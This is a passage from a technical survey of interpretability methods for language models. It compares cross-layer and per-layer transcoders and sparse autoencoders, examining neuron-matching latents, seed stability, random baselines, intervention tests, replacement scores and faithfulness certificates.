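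where each $u$ is the vector the model uses to score that word. The latent's encoder does not appear in this formula. Any vector that points from " selling" toward " sell" would have the same effect, including one that a researcher made up. Steering the latent shows what its output does, but the disagreement between the tools is about what causes that output. In May 2026, Anthropic reported in its informal updates that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model, which also suggests that steering mostly tests what comes after a feature.

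Lange and colleagues steered at $-0.7$ times, which apparently means that they multiplied each activation by $-0.7$. These latents are never negative on real text, so setting them to zero would have been a better test of whether the model relies on them.

Changing the prompt would test the two accounts more directly. If the licence read "publishing, distributing, sublicensing, and/or" and the model predicted " selling", it would have to be using the form of the verbs, because the memorised text contains " sell". That would support the PLT's account, although the model might still rely on memory when given the original wording.

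### Disagreement as evidence

A disagreement between two tools does carry some information, even without a known circuit. Suppose $D$ measures how far apart two circuits are, and satisfies the triangle inequality. Then

$$D(\text{CLT}, \text{PLT}) \le D(\text{CLT}, \text{model}) + D(\text{PLT}, \text{model}).$$

At least one of the tools must therefore be wrong by at least half the distance between their circuits. The inequality doesn't identify which one, and researchers have no agreed measure of distance between circuits. Two accurate graphs can also look different because one merges layers that the other lists separately.

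Even if the two kinds of transcoder agreed, both could be wrong. Both learn to reproduce the same activity with few active latents, so both can memorise a common input in the same way, as Olah's single-layer transcoder did.

It would also help to know how often PLTs from different training runs produce different circuits. If two PLTs differed as much on the licence as the PLT and CLT do, cross-layer decoders would be an unlikely explanation. Lange and colleagues say they started the project because results that looked robust with PLTs often failed to replicate with CLTs. They also found CLT latents harder to steer than they had expected. But they describe only the licence in detail, so we don't know how often PLT and CLT results conflict.

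### Newer open CLTs

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides CLTs for two small Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The same team also trained single-layer transcoders for these models, so researchers can now make this comparison without combining dictionaries from different sources.

Their own comparison was of graph size. On the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", a CLT needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders to account for a given share of the influence on the output. This agrees with Ameisen and colleagues' results, but a CLT that skipped steps would also produce a smaller graph.

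The way McDougall and colleagues initialized their CLTs could even encourage skipping. To save computation, they built each CLT from trained single-layer models, beginning with the earliest layers. Whenever they chose a latent, they excluded the later latents most similar to it, to avoid duplicates. They measured similarity by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder and the later latent's encoder. That dot product also gives the strength of a connection in a circuit, so a high value may mean either that the two latents represent the same thing or that the first is an input to the second. The procedure could therefore remove the second step of a real circuit before training began. Training might restore it, but nobody has reported testing this.

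*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides open software for training CLTs. Its dictionaries for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explained about 70% to 80% of the variance, with a replacement score of about 0.8. The Neuronpedia report found that CLTs had better replacement scores than PLTs on these two models, even with the same number of parameters. A researcher choosing by these scores would choose the CLT, but the scores don't detect skipped steps.

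## Comparisons with neurons, retrained dictionaries and random baselines

Because a disagreement between two transcoders doesn't show which one is wrong, researchers have also compared dictionaries with the model's own neurons, with dictionaries retrained from a different random start, and with dictionaries that have some weights frozen at random values. If latents represent something in the model, most of them should reappear in a second training run, and the dictionary should clearly outperform one with partly random weights. Latents need not match single neurons, but one that does at least corresponds to something the model computes.

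### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski traced circuits both with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and directly in neurons, and found that the two kinds of circuit shared many units. They then compared 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the underlying Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

These models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w_i^{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_i^{\text{up}} \cdot x.$$

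For large positive $g_i$, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, so the neuron's output is roughly $g_i u_i$. If the two factors are similar in size, the neuron responds most to changes along $w_i^{\text{up}} + w_i^{\text{gate}}$ when its output is positive, and along $w_i^{\text{up}} - w_i^{\text{gate}}$ when its output is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, each with its own input and output direction.

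They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 to the directions of the same neuron. Such matches would hardly ever arise by chance, because each layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 neurons in 2,560 dimensions, and a random direction would have a similarity of only about 0.09 to the closest one.

The table shows how common neuron features are in six of the transcoders. The middle columns describe the layer two thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column averages over the second half of the model, with a threshold of 0.7.

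| Model | Share of latents | Share of latent activity | Share of activity, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6% | 58% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 64% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16% | 74% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 83% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9% | 57% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 65% | 34% |

Across all 13 transcoders, the average for the second half ranged from 14% to 59%. Neuron features are a minority of latents but on average fire more than ten times as often as the others. In attribution graphs, they also made up about 40% or more of the nodes in the last third of the layers.

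Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching these off lowered accuracy from 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same small set of directions, and removing their contributions lowered accuracy to 31%. Of these latents, 63 each closely matched one of the neurons. The other 24 had no noticeable effect when removed alone, so Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of incomplete training. But removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75%, so the other 24 evidently matter once the 63 are gone, and dismissing them seems premature.

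However, neurons are not a ground truth. If a model spreads one feature over 20 neurons, as in Korznikov and colleagues' imitation of a sparse MLP, the correct latent for that feature will match none of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a possible case in Gemma 3 4B. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons fire in layer 22. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had latents that responded only to "red". One of these had a similarity of 0.85 to a weighted sum of four neurons, compared with 0.73 to the best single neuron.

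### Jacobian alignment

Olah proposed matching Jacobians during training, but researchers can also use them to evaluate a finished transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, treating each matrix as one long vector:

$$\frac{\langle J_{\text{MLP}},\, J_{\text{TC}} \rangle}{\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} \rVert_F\, \lVert J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^\top .$$

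Since $J_{\text{TC}}$ is a sum over active latents, the alignment can also be computed for a subset of them. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Neuron features alone scored the same, while the other latents scored only about 0.05. The pattern was similar in the late layers of all six Gemma transcoders tested, except the last few layers, where the other latents did better for unknown reasons.

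When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only as many MLP neurons as the transcoder had active latents, the neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder in late layers, so the limit on active latents does not explain the low total.

A latent would score poorly if it merged neurons that work separately. Suppose $n$ neurons are active, with perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions, and a single latent reads the sum of the inputs and writes the sum of the outputs. Its alignment with the true Jacobian is

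$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 0.58 for three neurons and 0.32 for ten. Olah's memorising latent, which replaced three separate neurons on a repeated input, would score 0.58 there. The low scores of the other latents are therefore compatible with the kind of merging that a sparsity penalty rewards. But latents unrelated to the MLP's computation would also score poorly, and the measure cannot separate the two explanations.

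### Better reconstruction, worse predictions

Shabalin and Piotrowski's corrected neurons, described earlier, preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did despite a higher reconstruction error. Adding a direct connection from the layer's input to its output reduced this error but did not preserve the predictions any better.

Transcoders had a clear advantage over neurons in detecting common two-word phrases such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of these phrases on Gemma 3 4B, choosing the best single latent and the best single neuron for each. For 76% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the latent contained the phrase, which almost never happened for neurons. On 113 more general classification tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoders on average in every model.

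A sparsity penalty would favor using one latent for a whole phrase, whether or not the model treats the phrase as a unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents the features that only transcoders find.

### Neuron alignment in cross-layer transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two open cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and found that latents that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less, with correlations between -0.59 and -0.93 depending on the model and layer. They suggest that cross-layer connections may not follow the model's own computation, but call this result preliminary.

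Skipped steps would explain this. Features that several layers build together could also explain it, because their latents should write to all those layers and need not resemble any single neuron.

### Training a transcoder twice

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. A latent counted as recurring if the other transcoder had one whose encoder and decoder both matched it with a similarity above 0.7. These are the results for TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 latents active at a time:

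| Latents in the dictionary | Recurring | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About 90% of neuron features recurred at every dictionary size. Of the other latents, about 9% recurred in the smallest dictionary and 1% in the largest. The largest dictionary was about 32 times the size of the smallest but had only slightly more than twice as many recurring latents, barely more than the 20,480 units Shabalin and Piotrowski get from the layer's neurons. Recurring latents accounted for only 30% of latent activity in the smallest dictionary and 14% in the largest, so a circuit traced in one of these transcoders would consist mostly of latents that might not recur in another run.

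JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. With 262,000 latents, 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features, so most of the stable latents did not copy a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these other latents, which weaken the claim that neuron features are the only consistent structure transcoders learn.

JumpReLU's extra stability may be due more to the training software than to JumpReLU itself. With the same software, 28,000 latents recurred in a TopK transcoder of the same size, about a third of the 83,000 that were active on a sample of text. About a third of the JumpReLU transcoder's 202,000 active latents also recurred. In the TopK transcoders in the table, which were trained with different software, only about 8% of the active latents recurred at this size.

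### Latents that stay near their random start

In the TopK transcoders, part of the instability comes from latents that hardly move during training. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each latent's final encoder direction with its random starting direction. Latents that matched neurons had a median similarity close to zero, so they typically kept little of their starting direction. The other latents had a median of 0.48, and many were above 0.8. Latents that match neurons fire more often and so receive more training, but this did not fully account for the difference. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active latents had turned substantially, whether or not they matched neurons.

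If latents stay near their starting directions, the choice of those directions matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried neuron initialisation, which starts each encoder vector at a random neuron's input direction plus some noise. In a dictionary of 256,000 latents, this raised the share with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%.

With 32 active latents, neuron initialisation raised unexplained variance from 19.5% to 20.9%, but it brought the model's predictions slightly closer to the original and raised Jacobian alignment from 0.225 to 0.238. So two very different dictionaries can do about equally well on the same objective. The TopK limit allows the transcoder to stay close to neurons but does little to move it toward them.

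### Training an SAE twice

The instability was reported earlier for SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026, first released in January 2025), Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They paired the latents once by encoder and once by decoder, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing between two sets. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7.

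Pairs of TopK SAEs shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M, with 32,000 latents each, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its closest match in the paired SAE was only 0.10.

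In their experiments on GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. On Pythia, weakening sparsity by raising the number of active latents in TopK SAEs reduced the overlap. The Pythia result fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature experiment, in which training could produce many different dictionaries when L0 was too high.

Agreement between runs does not guarantee that their dictionary is correct, though, because an L0 that is too low could lead every run to the same wrong one. Paulo and Belrose also doubt that feature absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, because at a lower L0 absorption is more common but disagreement is less common.

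Too little training also makes latents less reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with one trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction at these smaller amounts was already close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million. Stopping training when the reconstruction error levels off would therefore be too early for the latents to be reproducible.

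Some of the unshared latents may describe the same thing in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur between runs. For example, two SAEs might cover the same plane with differently rotated sets of directions. A sparsity term should select one rotation if the model's features in that plane are rarely active together. If those features vary continuously, as a feature for the position in a line of text might, there may be no single right rotation.

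Dictionaries can also be similar because they started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection had the same random seed. Some latents stay close to their starting weights, so researchers who compare dictionaries from one collection should check whether they share a seed before treating matches as evidence about the model.

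### Recovery of 3,200 known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026, since revised) tests SAEs on known features and against random baselines. Anton Korznikov's team, which includes all three builders of the sparse language model described earlier, generated data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active at once, each independently of the others. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so their size and sparsity matched the data.

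In the simpler version of the test, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8.

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

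This data had 20 active features, far more than the six or so that an L1 penalty can reliably select from 3,200 candidates in 100 dimensions, according to a rule of thumb. By the same rule, Gemma-2-2B probably exceeds its limit by much less. However, TopK succeeded in the simpler version, so crowding did not make the features impossible to learn.

### Dictionaries with random parts

For language models, Korznikov's team trained three kinds of SAE that could learn only part of what a normal one learns:

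- A frozen decoder kept its random directions throughout training.
- A soft-frozen decoder could move, but each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start.
- A frozen encoder kept its random input directions, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing here uses one latent per concept. In the editing test, researchers swap latents between two inputs, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", to change one fact (the country) without changing others (the language).

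| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model used written descriptions to predict where latents would fire, with 90% accuracy for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov's team concludes that good scores on such tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

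That conclusion holds, but the paper's headline figures make the baselines look closer to the trained SAE than they are, because they use the best baseline for each test (the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing). No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

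The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ any feature direction perpendicular to it. The latent may then move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. In 2,304 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.02. Korznikov's team calculates that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any decoder direction is below $10^{-315}$, but this concerns an exact match, and a partial match is always possible. With the limit raised to 0.95, a latent can still reach a similarity of 0.31. The editing score then falls only to 0.68 and probing accuracy to 0.64.

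So the soft-frozen SAE may have learned real features imperfectly. The fully frozen SAE, whose decoder directions are random, did clearly worse on editing in this layer, although its trained encoder could still detect concepts. In the other two layers, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing and the frozen ones about 0.49, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

Another baseline is a language model with random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on such models and found latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to many settings. A random model's activations still carry information about the input words, so a latent can respond consistently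 to certain words without representing anything the model has learned.

Chanin audited SAEBench and found that two of its measures, which both check whether deleting a concept's latents has the intended effect, were too unreliable to use at their standard settings. The other measures he examined were also noisier and less able to distinguish between SAEs than researchers had assumed.

A random control can also show which latents carry information about a particular task. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gave each of 512 very active latents in Pythia-70M a synthetic counterpart with the same correlations but no link to the task. Only 129 latents were clearly more useful than their counterparts for judging whether a film review was positive. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlation, but they may well be useful for other tasks.

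### Is sparsity responsible?

None of these studies varies only the sparsity penalty, so they give weaker evidence about its effects than the toy networks do. Similar failures can also occur without a sparsity term. Shabalin and Piotrowski found them in ordinary gated MLPs trained only on reconstruction error to imitate an MLP in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B.

An imitator with as many neurons as the original recovered 73% of the original's neurons, at a similarity threshold of 0.7. With half as many neurons it recovered 28%, and with an eighth it recovered only 0.9% but still explained 85% of the variance. The neurons it missed were mostly the less active ones. An imitator can therefore match the original well without having the same units, even without pressure toward sparsity. However, having too few neurons can't fully explain the transcoders' results, because some transcoders had over ten times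 as many latents as the MLP had neurons.

The synthetic test gives better evidence that the form of the sparsity constraint matters. TopK and BatchTopK had the same average limit, but BatchTopK can use more latents on some inputs than on others. This flexibility should suit the data better, because the number of active features varied, mostly between 11 and 29. Yet in the simpler version of the test, TopK recovered nearly every feature and BatchTopK almost none. Korznikov's team suggests that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

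The size of this advantage depends on the data. In Tang and colleagues' less crowded benchmark, TopK and BatchTopK did about equally well. On SynthSAEBench data, Korznikov's team again found TopK best and Matryoshka worst, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs learned the best features. The two teams evidently used different training settings, which can apparently reverse the ranking.

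Korznikov's team calls TopK's success an artefact of the simplified data, because on Gemma-2-2B the frozen versions of TopK also came close to the trained one. But the team also argues that those tests can't reveal whether an SAE has found the true features, so they can't show that TopK lost its advantage on Gemma-2-2B. The seed comparisons are also inconclusive. TopK SAEs agreed less between runs than L1 SAEs did, but Paulo and Belrose suspect that TopK's abrupt cut-off makes it easier for training to get stuck at different solutions.

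## Intervention tests of transcoder circuits

Retraining a dictionary can show that its latents are unstable, but not whether the model performs the steps in a particular circuit. To test that, researchers change a latent, insert the change into the original model, and compare the effect with the replacement model's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues ran extensive tests like this on their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), and the results are the best published evidence for trusting CLT circuits.

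### How the test works

Suppose a graph shows latent A activating latent B, which activates latent C, which promotes some word. If the model works this way, suppressing A should weaken B, which should weaken C and make the word less likely.

A CLT latent writes to several layers. Subtracting its contribution at each of them while the model runs may count its effect twice, because the change at layer 2 may already have altered layer 3. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold those outputs fixed, and let the model run normally after the range ends. They keep attention patterns as they were in the original run.

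With attention frozen, A affects B through fixed linear connections, so the experiment will almost always confirm that link, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The effects on C and the word are the informative ones, because they depend on how the model's own later layers respond.

The open Circuit Tracer library uses a different method by default, iterative patching, which recalculates the latents inside the range after each change (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). This includes more of the indirect effects, but it relies on the transcoder to calculate them, and errors can build up.

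For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the right tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same pattern would have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6.

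Interventions can also replace one intermediate step with another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced a transcoder's Texas latent with a California one, and the original model then named Sacramento as the capital.

### How well the predictions matched

Ameisen and colleagues removed every active latent, one at a time, on 20 prompts. A latent's influence in the graph, summed over all paths to the output, was a better predictor of the effect of its removal on the model's output than its activation or its direct connection to the output. Influence also predicted how much removing one latent would change another, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Few pairs of latents had a large influence but no measured effect, or the reverse. Some of this agreement comes from the direct links that the method almost guarantees.

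A broader test compared the 18-layer model with its local replacement model. They made the same change to both models at one token and compared how the later activity shifted. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Even if the replacement's shift had the best possible size, a similarity of 0.8 would leave an error of

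$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36,$$

so most of the error at that point is in the direction of the shift.

The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. The direction stayed correlated with the true one, but the size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors cause the errors in size. They also found that larger dictionaries reconstructed the model's activity better but matched the direction slightly less well and the size much less well.

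Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) scored similarly to CLTs on direction. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs may benefit here from shorter paths through the replacement model.

Their comparison with neurons used other measures. They set weakly active neurons to zero and treated the rest as features. CLTs did better than PLTs, and both did clearly better than the neurons, at matching the model's most likely next token, at interpretability, and at accounting for the output in graphs. Later results are more favorable to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed the original result for unmodified neurons,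 but not for the corrected neurons described earlier.

These results make a strong case for CLTs. They give simpler graphs, their latents have the predicted effects in many case studies, and their responses to perturbations are about as accurate as those of PLTs. If CLTs routinely replaced most of a model's computation with shortcuts, we would expect their responses to be clearly less accurate than those of PLTs.

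### Would these tests catch a skipped step?

The result of an intervention test depends on what the researchers change. This is easy to calculate in the Boolean toy network, where a CLT skipped the second of two steps. On the input $(1,-1,-1,1)$, the values $e$, $h$ and $i = \text{ReLU}(e+h-1)$ are all 1, and the hand-built lookup table produces all three with one latent.

Suppose we weaken that latent by a small amount $\delta$. In the network, $e$ and $h$ each fall by $\delta$, so $i$ falls by $2\delta$. The table predicts that all three fall by $\delta$. If we instead lower only $e$ by $\delta$, the network lowers $i$ by the same amount, but the table leaves $i$ unchanged. The scores are as follows:

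| Change | Cosine similarity | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the latent completely | 1.00 | 0 |
| Weaken the latent slightly | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Lower $e$ slightly | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Removing the latent would seem to fully confirm the wrong circuit. Only changing an intermediate value clearly shows that the table has skipped a step, and none of the table's latents active on this input changes $e$ alone.

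Ameisen and colleagues tried altering an earlier latent, adding a random direction, and adding the direction that a latent reads. They consider the first method the most natural, because random directions may have little effect on the model. But altering the dictionary's own latents is also the weakest test for this error. In a language model, finding the equivalent of $e$ requires evidence from outside the CLT, such as a probe, a neuron or a PLT latent.

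The similar scores of CLTs and PLTs therefore provide limited reassurance, because an average of 0.8 could include many skipped steps, or none if other errors explain the shortfall from a perfect score.

### Limits that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge

Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse. They usually changed whole groups of latents and checked only whether the effects went in the right direction. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result more likely. Setting latents to zero often did too little to change the output, so they reversed their sign or used larger factors. In the acronym circuit, the "say _A" group, which contained one latent, had little effect until they multiplied its activation by $-5$.

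They write that a graph would ideally let researchers predict how changing any latent at any layer affects any other. Their graphs predict these effects well over a few layers but much worse over many.

Graphs can also miss a step for reasons unrelated to sparsity. Given the question "In what year did World War II end?" and three answer options, the model answered (B), 1945. The graph traced this to a latent for tokens following "(b)" that fires on the correct answer, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model did this through attention, and these graphs take attention patterns as given. Perturbation tests that freeze attention in both models cannot detect this problem.

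An intervention may also succeed without identifying a mechanism. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes, with latents for the planned word already active at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the experiment with smaller open models and open CLTs. It reproduced the shape of the intervention curve and located where the intervention acts, but none of its probes found the planned-word features at the line break. The smaller models may respond similarly to the intervention for a different reason, or the probes may have missed the features.

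### Replacement and completeness scores

Researchers more often judge circuits by two scores calculated from the graph alone. Both measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes, which represent activity the transcoder did not reconstruct.

To calculate them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled weights, the total influence between nodes over paths of any length is

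$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Error nodes and prompt tokens have no inputs, so every path traced back from the output ends at one or the other. The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from prompt tokens rather than error nodes.

The completeness score looks at one link at a time. If $w_n$ is the influence of node $n$ on the output and $q_n$ is the share of that node's input that comes from errors, the score is

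$$1 - \frac{\sum_n w_n q_n}{\sum_n w_n}.$$

The difference matters for long paths. Suppose a fifth of every node's input comes from errors. The completeness score is 0.8 regardless of path length. The replacement score is $0.8^3 = 0.51$ if every path has three links and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if every path has two. A transcoder that skips a step can therefore get a better replacement score without reconstructing anything more accurately.

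This goes a long way toward explaining why CLTs score higher. In Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, the completeness scores were almost the same, 0.80 for a CLT and 0.78 for PLTs, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. With the average path lengths reported earlier, the simple formula gives

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40.$$

The path lengths and scores appear to come from different prompts, so the close match is partly luck. But most of the CLT's advantage evidently comes from having fewer links. Legitimately combining several layers that build the same feature would shorten the paths and raise the score, but so would skipping a step.

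Better predictions do not guarantee a better replacement score either. In the report on Neuronpedia, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders to match the original model's predictions. This reduced the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' predictions differ, from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that using all of the model's own neurons gives a perfect score of 1, because there is no reconstruction error. The resulting graph would be faithful but far too large to understand.

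The scores also depend on which latents are counted. Ameisen and colleagues treat latents pruned from a graph as errors, so cutting one acronym graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the Neuronpedia version of the scores and counts only latents placed in a named group. Two scores are comparable only if the latents were selected in the same way.

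### A certificate for SAEs

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a mathematical guarantee of what they call faithfulness. They replace the activity at one layer with its SAE reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure how well it predicts text. They then use this SAE version to put an upper limit on the original model's loss:

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta .$$

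$R(M)$ is the original model's average loss on new text. $R(h)$ is the loss of the SAE version when restricted to latents that appeared in an earlier sample. The term $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction, $\eta$ is the share of inputs that need other latents, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. A further term accounts for the limited number of test sequences.

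The guarantee requires the test sequences to be independent samples from the same kind of text as the new inputs, so it does not cover other kinds of text. It also requires the researchers to have fixed the model, the SAE and the set of latents before testing, and it uses a smoothed loss that cannot become infinite.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate informative if the limit is below the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. For Llama 3 8B, that loss is 17.0 bits per token, while the model's own loss is 5.3. The table shows the limit with unlimited test data:

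| Layer | Extra loss from the SAE | Same most likely token | Limit on the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.4 bits | 1% | 26.3 bits |
| 16 | 5.4 bits | 18% | 17.05 bits |
| 20 | 3.5 bits | 36% | 12.5 bits |
| 24 | 2.6 bits | 47% | 10.7 bits |
| 30 | 0.9 bits | 67% | 7.2 bits |

Layers 4 and 16 fail, but layer 20 passes even though the SAE version agrees with the model on the most likely token only 36% of the time. It can pass because the standard is very generous. If the SAE makes predictions worse on almost every input, $R(h)$ is about $R(M) + \epsilon$, so the limit is roughly $R(M) + 2\epsilon$. This limit stays below 17.0 as long as the SAE adds less than about 5.8 bits per token and the selected latents cover nearly all inputs. Testing the original model directly gives a tighter limit on its loss, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge, but provides no information about the SAE.

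Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the certificate covers the model's predictive behaviour, not the meaning or causal role of individual latents. The toy network's CLT would get the best possible result on the same measurement even though it skips a step.

### Does the mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

A reader of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argued that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on new kinds of input. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. For example, two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no test of their answers would show that their circuits differ.

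The reader proposed testing the toy network's transcoders on inputs other than 1 and $-1$. For example, on $(0.5, -1, -1, 1)$ the network computes $e = 0.5$, $h = 1$ and $i = 0.5$. The lookup-table latent, $\text{JumpReLU}_3(p \cdot x)$ with $p = (1,-1,-1,1)$, falls from 4 to 3.5, so the table gives 0.875 for all three. Both sides of the dispute would count this as a failure, although the table was perfect on all 16 training inputs.

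Running a PLT on the same input would help distinguish memorising from skipping a step. A PLT with a lookup table in its first layer and the true second step would give $i = \text{ReLU}(0.875 + 0.875 - 1) = 0.75$, which is also wrong. But if researchers gave its second layer the network's own $e$ and $h$, the PLT would give the correct 0.5. The CLT would still give 0.875, because its value for $i$ does not depend on $e$ or $h$.

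The test could therefore show whether a particular transcoder generalises and whether PLTs generalise better than CLTs, but it could not show that a transcoder that passes is faithful. For example, the one-step formula given earlier would pass on every input between $-1$ and 1. Testing a wider range would reveal the error, since on $(1.5, -1, 1, 1)$ the network gives $i = 0.5$ and the formula gives 0. But on any limited range, a single layer with enough neurons can match the network as closely as we like.

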